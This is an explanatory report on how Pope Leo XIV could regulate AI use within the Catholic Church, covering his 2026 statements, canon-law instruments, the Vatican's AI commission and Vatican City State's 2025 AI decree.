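# How Pope Leo XIV could regulate the use of AI inside the Catholic Church

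## The August 2026 address and the question it raised

Pope Leo XIV, an American who became head of the Catholic Church in May 2025, has made artificial intelligence one of the main subjects of his papacy. He has written and spoken mostly about the world outside the Church: the companies that build AI, the governments that might regulate it, and the workers and families it affects. But the Church uses AI too. Bishops' offices publish documents, priests preach, Catholic schools and charities employ large staffs, and Church courts decide whether marriages were valid. People in all of these places can now use generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. Large language models are the kind that produces text and powers chatbots.

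The pope has unusual power over how the Catholic Church uses AI, because he makes its law. In August 2026 he told a group of politicians what good law on new technology should do. The Pillar, a Catholic news site, then suggested that the same advice might apply to Church law.

### The Church's governing bodies and their laws

Newspapers use "the Vatican" for several bodies with different laws and staff, and who must follow a rule on AI depends on which body makes it. The Holy See is the central government of the Catholic Church, headed by the pope. He governs the worldwide Church through a set of offices called the Roman Curia, whose departments are called dicasteries. Vatican City State is a small state in Rome, which the pope also rules, with its own civil laws and an administration called the Governorate. Outside Rome, the Church's basic unit is the diocese, a territory under a bishop.

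Canon law is the Church's body of law. For most Catholics, its main text is the Code of Canon Law, whose numbered provisions are called canons. Universal law covers the whole Church and normally comes from the pope. Particular law covers one territory or group, as when a bishop legislates for his diocese.

An attendant at the Vatican Museums who consults a chatbot on duty is subject to the law of Vatican City State. An official in a dicastery works for the Holy See, under the Curia's regulations. A parish priest in Ohio who asks the same chatbot for a homily has to look to his bishop and canon law, and the Governorate's decrees on AI don't apply to him.

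### *Magnifica humanitas*, nos. 106 and 107

Leo set out his views on AI at length in *Magnifica humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), an encyclical, or formal papal teaching letter. He signed it on 15 May 2026, and the Holy See published it ten days later. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) notes that he signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the Industrial Revolution. PBS summarised the earlier letter's subjects as workers' rights, the limits of capitalism and what states and employers owed to workers, and described the new encyclical as the latest of many papal attempts to adapt *Rerum novarum* to the problems of the day. Leo XIV had cited it at the start of his papacy because he thinks AI raises the same questions that factories once did.

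When Leo spoke to the politicians in August, he quoted paragraphs 106 and 107 of his encyclical. Paragraph 106 lists four requirements for governing AI: strong laws, supervision by independent bodies, well-informed users, and a political system "that does not abdicate its responsibility". On this account, a good law would still fail if nobody outside the company checked the company's behavior, or if users did not understand what the product was.

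No. 107 concerns the ethics that developers build into AI systems. A company that trains a chatbot decides, for example, which requests the system should refuse and which opinions it should treat as reasonable. Leo wants people to discuss these "ethical frameworks" openly and hold them to "shared standards of social justice".

An encyclical teaches but does not by itself add a canon to the Code, and a Church court could hardly fault a diocese for falling short of no. 106. Making the two paragraphs binding on a parish or a tribunal would require a legal act by someone with the authority to make one.

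### What Leo asked of lawmakers

The politicians belonged to the International Catholic Legislators Network. Arocho Esteves (2026), in *AI must serve common good, not dominate humanity, pope tells lawmakers*, reported for OSV News that the network dates from 2010, offers religious formation and expert teaching to Christians in public office, and met in Rome from 20 to 23 August. Dedinsky (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV Warns Lawmakers about the Danger of AI to Families*, calls it non-partisan. The audience was a regular event. The Holy See Press Office's *Audience with participants in the International Catholic Legislators Network* (2025) records that Leo received the group in the same hall on 23 August 2025. The 2026 meeting had a new theme, "Human Dignity and Artificial Intelligence: Challenges, Chances and Control".

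Leo spoke to them on Friday 21 August. The central passage of the official English text, *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting* (2026), lists what "sound legislation" should do. Such laws should encourage scientific and technical creativity while safeguarding fundamental rights and freedoms. They should also shield users from exploitation, protect their privacy, "ensure transparency in the use of emerging technologies", and make sure those technologies strengthen democratic institutions. He told them that lawmakers should guide innovation wisely and not hinder it, citing a speech that his predecessor, Francis, gave to the same network in 2021.

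He then cited the two paragraphs of the encyclical. He added that oversight can operate at "local, national and international" levels and should prevent any single ideology or interest from dictating the values in AI systems.

Leo attached no particular measures to these aims. Transparency alone could lead to different laws, each binding different people. A legislator could take it to mean that a chatbot must identify itself as a machine, that a publisher must label a synthetic photograph, or that a social media company must explain how it ranks posts.

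The rest of the speech dealt with harms. Leo XIV warned that poorer nations could come to depend on richer ones for their technology, and that innovation might lead to "ideological or economic colonialism". He saw "a subtle form of domination" where algorithms decide who is visible, where platforms shape public debate without answering to anyone, and where companies put optimising systems above workers' dignity. He spent a long paragraph on the family, which he thinks AI can damage by replacing relationships with simulations, flooding young people with content that "distorts desire", and making family life economically insecure. He asked the legislators for policies that support marriage, parents and the young.

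### From advice to lawmakers to the law of the Church

The Pillar published its article within a week. It noted that the pope had told lawmakers to protect users, privacy and transparency. He was speaking to them as their pastor, but he is also "himself a legislator", the one who makes law for the universal Church. The site therefore suggested that his words "might well be taken to apply to the ecclesial society" and its laws as much as to any other society.

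The Pillar supported this partly by pointing to Vatican City State, where a decree on AI took effect in January 2025, before Leo's election. The decree set up a commission to propose further laws, which would need the pope's approval and would affect the museums, health service, courts, police and firefighters, among others. The Pillar suggested that the project could be a small test case for Leo's larger role as lawmaker of the whole Church.

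Dioceses, especially in the United States, have begun to write their own AI policies, and Catholic Charities USA issued an ethics guide that same August. The Pillar also thought that some dioceses were probably waiting for the Holy See. They may want universal law as a framework for local rules, and they may also want Rome's backing, since a bishop can more easily defend an unpopular AI policy if Rome supports it. The article then went through the areas where a rule might apply, including preaching, sacred images, disclosure, employment and marriage tribunals.

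Nothing in the August address suggests that Leo XIV was speaking about the Church's own law. He addressed his listeners as "Dear legislators", talked about democratic institutions and ended by praying for their nations. He did not mention canon law or any use of AI by a parish, a diocese or the Curia. Popes do not legislate through speeches to visitors. The Pillar reported that Leo had not indicated any plan to revise universal canon law in response to AI.

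The reasons Leo gave support the inference better. He based his advice on the principles of the Church's social doctrine: the dignity of every person, the common good, the universal destination of goods (the idea that the goods of the earth are for everyone), subsidiarity and solidarity. He called these "the sure criteria for discernment". None of them applies only to states. If human dignity is the reason a company should tell people when it uses AI on them, it is hard to see what would excuse a diocesan office from telling its own parishioners when it does the same. The principles therefore make a fairly strong moral case for extending his advice from civil law to Church law, but they are much weaker evidence that Leo will do so.

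Subsidiarity, one of the five principles, is a reason not to make a universal law, or at least not a detailed one. It means that a larger body should leave to a smaller one whatever the smaller one can manage. A pope who applied it to AI might let bishops write their own rules and step in only where they could not cope or where their rules conflicted. That would fit the idea of oversight at several levels, with the diocese as the local one, but it would disappoint the dioceses that are waiting for Rome.

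Some parts of the advice are also easier to apply inside the Church than others. The advice on privacy is easy to apply because canon 220 of the Code already forbids anyone to violate another person's right to protect their own privacy. Applying the advice on transparency requires someone to decide what Church offices should disclose. Support for democratic institutions has no obvious counterpart, because the Church is not a democracy.

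Protection from exploitation would mean something different in canon law than in civil law. Civil legislators can regulate the companies that build and sell AI, but a pope has no such power over a software firm. A canon on AI would mostly govern Catholics as users and employers. It could specify which products a diocese should avoid or what it should ask of a supplier, but it could not control how the supplier trains a model.

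Independent oversight is the item that is difficult to apply to the Church. In a state, a regulator or a court can be independent of the government. In the Church, the pope holds supreme legislative, executive and judicial power, and a bishop holds all three powers in his diocese, subject to Rome, so it is unclear who could oversee either of them independently.

*The Catholic Church has had its own governance failures* (2026), a commentary from June, two months before the address, considers whether a Church with such a record has any standing to speak about AI regulation. It argues that AI companies cannot wholly regulate themselves because organisations are prone to bias and self-protection, and that any organisation, "whether a church or a bank", therefore needs outside perspectives. It also reads *Magnifica humanitas* as teaching that Church leaders can govern well only in community with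 the people they serve. If that reading is right, the encyclical already applies to how the Church governs itself, and The Pillar's inference has more support than the August speech alone provides.

Vatican City State is of limited use as a test case for universal canon law. It governs one small territory and a workforce with an identifiable employer, while canon law has to work in thousands of dioceses, under many different civil laws on data and employment, and often through volunteers. A bishop with two hundred parishes may be unable to enforce a rule that a museum administrator can enforce by speaking to a department head. Experience in the City State could still show whether a given definition of AI or duty to disclose makes sense in practice.

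Few other commentators in late August seem to have asked The Pillar's question. Fortune (2026) led with the warning about economic colonialism, Dedinsky with the danger to families, and Arocho Esteves with the call for oversight. All three treated the speech as advice to secular governments, which is the natural way to read it.

### Leo's appeals since August

Leo has continued to speak about AI, mainly to outsiders. On 28 August he received members of an institute that studies public administration (Holy See Press Office, *Audience with members of the "Institut International des Sciences Administratives"*, 2026). He praised its work on AI and, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope applauds institute's attention to AI*, warned against leaving decisions about life to machines. A month later, on the flight home from a visit to France, he told reporters that "we can't just sit back" (Dulle,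 *Pope Leo is not in 'panic mode' about an A.I. catastrophe*, 2026).

His fullest statement since then came on 30 October, before AI scientists and other experts. The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Holy See's advisory body on bioethics, had organised the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Leo XIV's address, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), offered five considerations. One was that the future of AI depends on human choices, so people may guide, change or refuse its applications. Another was that machines are tools, and that giving them legal personhood would leave anyone they harm facing "a faceless entity" (English text in Marcus, *Report from the Vatican*, 2026). Leo also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under effective human control, and he urged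 the states due to meet in Geneva in November to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He added that the benefits of the technology should reach those most in need.

The fifth consideration, which he called perhaps the most urgent, was about institutions. He told the scientists that the ethical principles are largely known already, but that the world lacks "institutions capable of putting these principles into practice", above all international ones. He wanted shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain a remedy for harm. He cited no. 107 of the encyclical again, this time together with no. 105. The Associated Press made the need for institutions the main point of its report, *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026).

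The same diagnosis could apply to the Church, which also has many principles on AI and few rules to carry them out. Leo did not make that connection, and none of his five considerations deals with AI in Church life. The Holy See's own commission on AI did take part in the meeting, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, said at a private session before the papal audience that he agreed with many of the physicist Max Tegmark's recommendations for what the commission might put forward.

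## How a pope makes rules for the Church, and who is drafting rules on AI

If Leo XIV wanted to require every Catholic office to disclose its use of AI, he could write the duty into the Code of Canon Law, issue it as a separate law, have a dicastery act, leave the matter to bishops, or publish advice. These options would differ greatly in legal force, even if the wording were the same.

Under canon 7 of the Code, a law comes into being when the legislator promulgates it, meaning publishes it officially, not when he signs it. Under canon 8, universal laws by default appear in the *Acta Apostolicae Sedis*, the Holy See's official gazette, and take effect three months after the date of the issue. Particular laws by default take effect one month after promulgation. The legislator may choose another date or place of publication, and recent popes have often used the Holy See's daily newspaper,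 *L'Osservatore Romano*. The instruments below run roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | When it takes effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amendment to the Code | The pope | Catholics of the Latin Church whom the canon concerns | Three months after publication, unless he sets another date |
| Separate papal law | The pope | Whomever the law covers, including Eastern Catholics if he so decides | Same as above |
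| General executory decree | A dicastery | Those already subject to the law that it applies | Same as above |
| Instruction | A dicastery | Officials who carry out the law | When they receive it, or on a date it sets |
| Decree of a bishops' conference | The conference, after Rome's review | The dioceses of that country or region | On a date the conference sets |
| Diocesan law | The bishop | His diocese | One month after promulgation, unless he sets another date |
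| Guidelines | Any Church authority | Nobody, unless someone with authority makes them binding | Depends on the act that adopts them |

### Laws that the pope makes himself

John Paul II promulgated the present Code in 1983, and popes have amended it many times since, usually by *motu proprio*, a document that a pope issues on his own initiative. Snow reports in *Pope Leo tightens Vatican governance rules, bringing order to an uneven inheritance* that Leo has already used this form to amend the fundamental law of Vatican City State, which governs the state and not the Church.

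An amendment to the Code can be very short. In January 2021 Francis's *Spiritus Domini* changed "lay men" to "lay persons" in one paragraph of canon 230, which allowed bishops to formally install women as lectors and acolytes, who read and serve at Mass. A canon on AI could be just as short, but a code has to last for decades, and wording about technology dates quickly. Canon 831, on clergy who discuss Catholic doctrine in broadcasts, still refers to radio and television.

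In 2019 Francis issued *Vos estis lux mundi* ("You are the light of the world"), a law separate from the Code, on sexual abuse and on bishops who cover it up. It gave dioceses a year to set up a system for reporting abuse. After a three-year trial period, Francis issued a permanent version in 2023. A separate law with a trial period looks like the better model for AI, because the pope could see how dioceses responded to a rule before he settled its wording.

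Francis's *Vos estis* also had the advantage of applying to the whole Church. The Code of Canon Law governs only the Latin Church, to which most Catholics belong. The 23 Eastern Catholic Churches, such as the Ukrainian Greek Catholic Church, are in communion with the pope but have their own code, which John Paul II promulgated in 1990. If Leo added a canon on AI to the Latin Code alone, it would bind a Latin parish in Chicago but not a Ukrainian Catholic parish nearby. To bind both, he would have to amend both codes or write a single law like *Vos estis*.

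Under canon 11, Church law of this kind binds only Catholics. A Catholic school that wants a Protestant maths teacher to follow a canon on AI has to write that requirement into her contract.

People who break a papal law do not always face a penalty, since many canons carry none. A bishop can order an official who ignores such a canon to comply. If the official persists after a warning, canon 1371 provides for penalties that include removal from office. Breaking a law also does not usually invalidate what the official did, because under canon 10 a law makes an act void only if it expressly provides for that. If the pope banned chatbots from diocesan offices and a chancellor drafted a decree with one anyway, the decree would still be valid unless the ban expressly made such decrees void.

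### Decrees and instructions from a dicastery

The dicasteries have executive power, so they can apply the pope's laws but cannot make their own unless he grants them that power for a particular case or approves their text in a special form that makes it his own act. Canons 29 to 34 set out what they can do without that grant or approval.

A general executory decree specifies how to apply an existing law or urges people to observe it. It binds the same people as the law. An instruction is narrower. It explains a law to the officials who must carry it out, and they must follow it when they do. In 2004, for example, the department for worship issued *Redemptionis Sacramentum*, an instruction on how priests should and should not celebrate Mass. If a decree or an instruction contradicts a law, the contradictory part has no force.

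Both instruments therefore need an existing law to build on, and existing laws cover only some of the issues AI raises. Canon 220 already protects privacy, so a dicastery could plausibly issue a decree under it that forbids offices to paste confidential files into a commercial chatbot. But no canon requires anyone to disclose how they wrote a document. A decree that imposed a general duty to disclose AI use would look like new law, and a diocese could object that the dicastery had exceeded its powers. To be safe, the dicastery would want the pope's special approval.

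An official who disregards a valid decree or instruction risks much the same consequences as one who disregards a canon. His superior can correct him, order him to comply and eventually punish him.

### Laws and guidelines from bishops

Under canon 455, bishops' conferences, the national or regional assemblies of bishops, can issue binding decrees only where universal law provides for them or the Holy See gives a special mandate. Two-thirds of a conference's voting members must approve the text, and the Holy See must review it before the conference promulgates it. On any other subject, each bishop keeps his own authority, and the conference cannot act for all of them unless every one agrees.

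The American bishops' response to the abuse crisis in 2002 shows the difference between a decree and a commitment. In Dallas that June, they adopted a charter setting out their promises and drew up a shorter set of "Essential Norms" on how dioceses must handle accusations. Rome asked for changes and approved the revised norms that December. The norms took effect as law for every diocese in the country in March 2003, but the charter never became law.

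No canon gives bishops' conferences power over AI as such, so a conference would probably need a mandate to make binding national rules. The US bishops set up an AI task force in September 2026. Christian (2026), in *US bishops form new task force over AI concerns*, describes bishops engaging technology leaders and lawmakers about AI and children's safety online. According to The Catholic Herald's *US bishops establish task force on artificial intelligence*, the group will deal with policies and practices that affect human dignity, religious liberty, democratic institutions, workers, families and vulnerable people. Most of that is public policy. The group might also advise dioceses, but the list does not suggest a decree on the Church's own use of AI.

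A diocesan bishop has more freedom to legislate. Canon 391 gives him legislative power in his diocese, and he can use it without a vote or Rome's approval. He cannot contradict a higher law, and he must make the laws himself. An AI policy that a communications director or human resources office sends out is not diocesan law unless the bishop promulgates it as such. Several US dioceses already have AI policies, and whether each one is law depends on who issued it and in what form. A Catholic who thinks a bishop's law conflicts with universal law can ask the Dicastery for Legislative Texts, the Curia's legal department, for a ruling.

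Bishops can avoid the limits on bishops' conferences by each passing the same law separately. German bishops agreed on one text for data protection, and in 2018 the bishop of each of the 27 German dioceses put it into force as his own law. The same method would work for AI wherever the bishops of a country agree, without any action by the pope.

Guidelines are the easiest to issue and change, and someone who ignores them breaks no canon. They can become binding if a bishop promulgates them as law, an employer writes them into contracts, or a superior orders a particular person to follow them. They can also be a first step toward law. When Vatican City State published its AI guidelines, Catholic News Service's *Vatican City State puts AI guidelines in place* reported that laws and regulations would follow.

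### The penal law of 2021, from draft to enforcement

A full amendment to the Code takes far longer than a set of guidelines. Book VI of the Code covers crimes and penalties, and by the 2000s the 1983 version had a poor reputation. It left bishops wide discretion over whether to punish, and many did not. In 2007 Benedict XVI told the Holy See's department for legislative texts to start revising it.

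The department circulated a draft in 2011 for comment from bishops' conferences, the Curia, religious orders and canon lawyers. More drafts followed under Francis. He signed the final version on 23 May 2021 in *Pascite gregem Dei* ("Tend the flock of God"), and the Holy See published it on 1 June. He promulgated it through *L'Osservatore Romano* and had it take effect on 8 December, which gave bishops and canon lawyers about six months to learn it. The revision had taken fourteen years, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed, since it first appeared in November 2022.

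The new text gives bishops less discretion. Under the revised canon 1341, a bishop must open a penal procedure once he sees that warnings and pastoral care will not be enough to restore justice, reform the offender and repair the scandal. Several offences now also apply to lay people who hold Church office.

Enforcement starts when a bishop or religious superior receives a plausible report. He has it investigated under canon 1717 and then chooses between a trial and a shorter administrative process. The accused can contest the outcome. Accusations that a cleric has abused a minor go to the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, which decides how the case proceeds. The dicastery revised its handbook for such cases in June 2022 to match the new law. The handbook is guidance and does not change the law, but diocesan officials are likely to consult it. Francis did not make corresponding changes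 to the Eastern code's penal law until 2023.

Some misuse of AI is already an offence under Book VI of the Code. A parish secretary who used an image generator to forge a baptismal certificate would fall under canon 1391, on false Church documents. An official who harmed someone by misusing his authority could fall under canon 1378, whether or not he used software. So there is little need for a list of AI crimes. The Code lacks ordinary rules on AI, such as when to disclose its use and what data to keep out of it, and a pope could add those without changing the penal law.

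Leo would still depend on bishops to apply his rules. The 1983 Code already made the sexual abuse of minors by clergy a crime, with dismissal from the priesthood among the possible penalties.

### The Inter-Dicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence

A commission in Rome is now drafting guidelines, which are at the bottom of the scale. Leo approved its creation on 3 May 2026 at an audience with Cardinal Michael Czerny, then prefect, or head, of the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, which deals with justice, migration, health and the environment. The legal text is a rescript, a written record of a papal decision. It is dated 12 May, and the Holy See Press Office released it on 16 May as *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (2026).

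Popes have sometimes changed the law by rescript, as Francis did in December 2019 when he lifted the rule of pontifical secrecy from abuse cases. Leo's rescript sets up the commission under article 28 of *Praedicate Evangelium*, the 2022 constitution of the Roman Curia, but changes no rule on AI. Its five short numbered points are mostly about membership. The coordinating body's task is to help the members collaborate and exchange information about their AI projects, "including policies on its use within the Holy See". The text gives the commission no power to issue a decree or to bind even its own members. Czerny described a broader purpose to the press, saying that the commission would help the Curia with AI "both internally and for the whole Church, and the whole world" (Fortune, 2026).

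Seven bodies each appoint a representative to the commission. Four are dicasteries: Integral Human Development, the Doctrine of the Faith, Culture and Education, and Communication. The others are the Pontifical Academies for Life, of Sciences and of Social Sciences. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's page on the commission, *Pope Leo XIV*, also lists three observers: the Secretariat of State, the Secretariat for the Economy and the Governorate. The Governorate has its own five-member commission on AI, which deals only with Vatican City State.

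Neither list includes the dicasteries for the clergy, for worship or for legislative texts, or any of the Holy See's courts. The members know a good deal about Catholic media, schools and doctrine, but homilies concern the dicasteries for clergy and worship, and the Apostolic Signatura, the Holy See's highest court, supervises diocesan tribunals. The Dicastery for Legislative Texts normally helps other dicasteries put decrees into proper legal form. The commission can consult any of these bodies informally, and may be doing so, but it would need the pope's approval to add one as a member, because the rescript requires that for any change in composition.

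The membership fits a body that studies AI and shares information. If Leo were planning to amend the Code, he would more likely start with the legal department, as Benedict did in 2007.

The commission first met on 17 June at Palazzo San Calisto in Rome. According to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026), the members described their existing work and broadly agreed on two roles for the commission. The first is to coordinate within the Holy See, where members would share information and reflect on how its institutions use AI. The second is to be a point of reference for the many AI initiatives elsewhere and keep in touch with universities, companies and bishops' conferences. The first steps "could include" mapping current initiatives, collecting themes, and working on guidelines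 for the use of AI within the Holy See.

On 30 June Leo named Sister Alessandra Smerilli to succeed Czerny. She is the first woman to lead the dicastery (O'Connell, 2026, *Pope Leo appoints Italian sister to top Vatican post*). Smerilli let Czerny keep coordinating the commission as prefect emeritus. Under the rescript, the dicastery has the coordinating role for one year, which can be renewed. After that the pope assigns the role to one of the seven members for a year at a time, so coordination could pass to another member before the guidelines are finished.

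Czerny told Rome Reports, a news agency that covers the Holy See, that the commission was only just beginning and met about once a month. The interview was published on 6 December, and InfoVaticana's *Czerny, sobre la comisión vaticana de IA* (2026) relays his remarks in Spanish. He listed three aims for the commission: to coordinate existing AI work in the Vatican, to help draft guidelines, and to engage with people interested in *Magnifica humanitas*. It also plans a website and wants to contact dioceses in different countries to learn what they already do.

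He hopes to propose guidelines for the Holy See, the Curia and local Churches, so that their administrators, priests and faithful use AI well. In June, the plan covered only the Holy See. Within the Holy See, the heads of offices could make the guidelines binding on their own staff fairly quickly. In a diocese, they would be advice unless the bishop adopted them or the pope made them law. They may still have a large effect, because a bishop with no policy and no lawyer who understands software may well copy what Rome sends him.

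The commission was three months old when The Pillar published its August article, but the article does not discuss it, perhaps because the commission has no legislative power. Dioceses will probably hear from the commission long before they see a new canon, though. Czerny's reported remarks give no date for the guidelines and leave their legal form unclear.

### Who could check that the Church follows its own rules

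Leo wants independent bodies to supervise AI, and in October he added that people harmed by it should have a way to obtain a remedy. If the Church followed this advice itself, someone outside a bishop's chain of command would need to inspect how his diocese uses AI, and a parishioner or employee would need somewhere to complain.

The Church's record supports this worry. Robert Hurley, who studies trust in organisations, wrote *The Catholic Church has had its own governance failures* for *America* magazine in June. His main example is the abuse of children by priests over decades. He blames a hierarchy too steep for honest self-examination, as well as secrecy, obedience and deference to clergy, which he says were "embedded in canon law and institutional culture".

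Hurley argues that this record doesn't disqualify the Church from advising on AI, because Leo understands these failures. The encyclical thanks journalists for helping the Church to reform. Hurley contrasts this with John Paul II's first formal statement on the abuse crisis, in 1993, which treated abuse mainly as sin and included a paragraph condemning "sensationalism" in the media. After the *Boston Globe*'s investigation in 2002, the Dallas charter changed how American dioceses protect children. Hurley thinks the Church learned from this experience and is well placed to advise others on AI.

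This is a reasonable defence of Leo's right to speak, but it is less reassuring about the Church's ability to supervise itself, because in Hurley's own account a newspaper forced the reform. He seems aware of this. Even child protection, on which nearly everyone agrees, requires bishops to share power with priests, religious sisters and lay people, and he writes that the Church has not fully embraced that. He also argues that in times of rapid change "learning must precede prescription", and praises Leo for not proposing specific regulations. Applied to Church law, his argument would favour guidelines now, with a planned review, over an early canon.

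The Dallas charter is also the nearest precedent for an audit. Under it, an outside firm regularly checks child protection in American dioceses, and the bishops' conference publishes the results. The system has worked well enough to last more than twenty years. But because the charter is not law, nobody could make a bishop take part, and the diocese of Lincoln, Nebraska, stayed out for about a decade. An AI audit based only on guidelines would have the same weakness. A separate papal law could make the audit compulsory.

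Inside the Holy See, the obvious candidate to examine software is the Auditor General, whose office Francis created in 2014 to audit the Holy See's finances. The office would need new staff and a new mandate. Its independence is also a concern. The first Auditor General, Libero Milone, left in 2017 and said officials had forced him out for finding irregularities. The Holy See accused him of illegally hiring a company to look into officials' private lives, which he denied. Whichever account is true, an auditor is in a weak position if the institution he audits can remove him.

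Germany has gone furthest towards an independent check under Church law. European Union law lets churches keep their own data protection rules if these match its standards and an independent authority supervises them. Under the German bishops' 2018 law, each bishop appoints a data protection supervisor for a fixed term and cannot give the supervisor instructions. The supervisor can investigate complaints, order Church bodies to change what they do, and fine some of those bodies. People can challenge a decision in a special Church court, which the bishops' conference set up with a mandate from Rome under canon 455.

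These supervisors already have authority over some uses of AI, such as a parish office entering its members' details into a chatbot, but not over an AI-written homily or a synthetic picture of a saint unless it involves personal data. The arrangement exists partly because the state would otherwise apply its own data protection law. Bishops in a country without such a law face no similar pressure.

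An auditor of AI use would also find it easy to check a diocese's list of approved products, its contracts with suppliers and its training records. The diocese has no comparable record of what a priest types into his own phone when preparing a homily, so an audit of preaching would rely largely on what priests chose to report. Neither the rescript nor Czerny's reported account of the guidelines mentions an auditor or a complaints procedure.

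## Vatican City State's AI guidelines of 2025

Vatican City State has had rules on AI since 1 January 2025, more than a year before Leo set up the commission that is drafting guidelines in the Curia. The rules date from the papacy of Francis, who asked G7 leaders in June 2024 for sound policies on AI. The Governorate of Vatican City State presented the rules as a response to that appeal and as its first attempt to regulate the technology. Axios' *The pope moves to police AI* (2026) described them as one of the world's first state-level AI frameworks.

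The rules are in Decree No. DCCII, the Pontifical Commission for Vatican City State's *Linee Guida in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024). The Pontifical Commission makes the state's laws unless the pope reserves a matter to himself. Cardinal Fernando Vérgez Alzaga, its president at the time, signed the decree on 16 December 2024. The decree's two articles put into force an annex of fifteen more. The annex binds the people it covers, despite its title of "Guidelines", because a body with legislative power promulgated it and most of it consists of duties and bans. It contains no penalties, so a museum official who ignored it would face ordinary staff discipline, if anything.

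### Who has to follow the decree

Article 1 limits the decree to the Governorate, within the state's territory and in the Governorate's work at certain Church properties in Italy that have special status under the Lateran Treaty of 1929. The decree covers the Governorate's departments, scientific bodies and staff, including the Vatican Museums, the police, the firefighters, the health service and, as Catholic News Service pointed out, the gardeners and trash collectors. It also covers the state's courts and outside suppliers, bidders and temporary professionals, so a software company that sells the museums a ticketing chatbot has to follow it.

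The decree does not cover dioceses or parishes. On its wording, it does not cover the Roman Curia either, since Article 1 names no dicastery. Article 2 of the *Legge Fondamentale dello Stato della Città del Vaticano* (2026), the Vatican City State constitution that Leo signed on 31 July, also keeps the state and its legal order distinct from the Curia. The Vatican Museums would therefore breach the decree by publishing a synthetic photograph without a label, but the Dicastery for Communication, which runs Vatican News, would not. *La inteligencia artificial en el estado de la Ciudad del Vaticano* (Nicolás Sans, Zamora García and Fernández Tamames, 2025) describes the decree as also covering activities connected with the Holy See. That seems too broad, although the Governorate's own staff remain subject to the decree when they do work for the Holy See.

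The Governorate may still affect the Curia's use of AI indirectly. Under articles 19 and 20 of the new constitution, it supplies services to the Holy See and has sole charge of network infrastructure. If it blocked a chatbot on that network, dicastery officials would presumably lose access, even though the decree does not apply to them.

### Definitions, principles and bans

Article 2 defines AI as computer systems and models that use automated processes to analyse data, learn from them, take decisions and carry out tasks that normally require human intelligence. This covers much more than generative AI. A separate definition of an "AI system" is close to the one in the European Union's AI Act, and Interaksyon's *A look at Vatican City’s new artificial intelligence law* reported that the guidelines drew on that law and its risk-based approach. However, they borrow only part of that approach.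 The decree defines "risk" once, as a use of data that makes harm highly probable, but does not sort AI systems into risk levels with different duties, as the EU law does.

Under article 3, everyone the decree covers must respect human dignity and the common good when they develop or use AI. They must also protect personal data, avoid discrimination, and take account of the state's security, economic sustainability and care for creation. The most practical duty in the article is to check how AI systems handle data, so that the results are correct, reliable and appropriate.

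Article 4 then bans AI systems that

- draw general conclusions about human beings, with discriminatory effects;
- use subliminal manipulation that could cause physical or psychological harm;
- prevent people with disabilities from using AI;
- create social inequalities that degrade human dignity and violate fundamental principles;
- endanger the state's security or public order and encourage crime;
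- have aims contrary to the pope's mission, the integrity of the Church or the Governorate's work;
- conflict with any other part of the guidelines.

Some of these bans would be hard to apply because the decree doesn't specify when a system creates a social inequality or what counts as a threat to the Church's integrity. The last item makes every breach a prohibited use, so a missing label is formally in the same class as subliminal manipulation.

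Most of the decree's articles read like the rules of a careful public administration, and the only work of papal teaching in its preamble is *Laudato si'*, Francis's encyclical on the environment. Nicolás Sans and colleagues consider the decree as much theological as legal, and write that it explicitly takes its inspiration from *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI from two of the Curia's dicasteries. But the note is dated 28 January 2025, six weeks after Vérgez signed the decree.

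### Rules for particular kinds of work

The second part of the annex goes through the Governorate's activities one by one. The table leaves out copyright and the courts, which need more explanation.

| Area | What the Governorate may use AI for | Main conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal data (art. 5) | Any use that respects the state's data protection regulation of April 2024 | Information in plain language, so that people can object to improper use of their data; no damage to the image of the state or the Church |
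| Health care (art. 6) | Better care and public hygiene | Patients must know about the AI systems in use; doctors keep their freedom of judgement; staff check and update the systems periodically |
| Museums and heritage (art. 8) | Conservation, management and visitors' enjoyment of the collections | No harm to the works; restorers follow internationally recognised methods |
| Infrastructure and services (art. 9) | Economic and environmental sustainability | The officials responsible keep their freedom of judgement; no threat to security |
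| Administration (art. 10) | Simpler and faster procedures | A human official remains solely responsible; one report on regulatory impact beforehand and another after six months |
| Employment (art. 11) | Training, safety and health at work | Transparency and no discrimination in recruitment; managers keep their power to decide |
| Security (art. 13) | A later regulation will set the rules | The same regulation will set these |

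The decree's duty to inform is clearest in health care. Patients must be told that the clinic uses AI, even if a doctor makes every decision. The duty to job applicants is less clear, because article 11 requires "transparency" in recruitment without specifying what the Governorate must tell them. Antonino Intersimone, who directs the Governorate's telecommunications and information systems, wrote more broadly in the Governorate of Vatican City State's *From the Heart of the State* (2025) that people must know when AI is influencing decisions that concern them. That would be a good general rule, but the decree states it explicitly only for patients.

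The article on employment protects managers' power to decide and gives workers no right to refuse AI. The guidelines leave security to a separate regulation, which is a more serious gap because facial recognition and other police tools are among the most intrusive uses of AI. Until that regulation appears, only the general principles, the bans and the data rules apply to the police. The data rules cover biometric data such as facial images, but only "so far as compatible".

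### The "IA" label and the ownership of AI content

Article 7 requires the label "IA", the initials of the Italian *intelligenza artificiale*, on texts, music, photographs, works of art, and audiovisual and radio content that the Governorate makes or reproduces with AI. The article requires only this label, although Nicolás Sans and colleagues write that the decree also guarantees the traceability of such content. A reader can learn from the label that AI had some part in a text, but not whether it wrote all of it or edited one paragraph.

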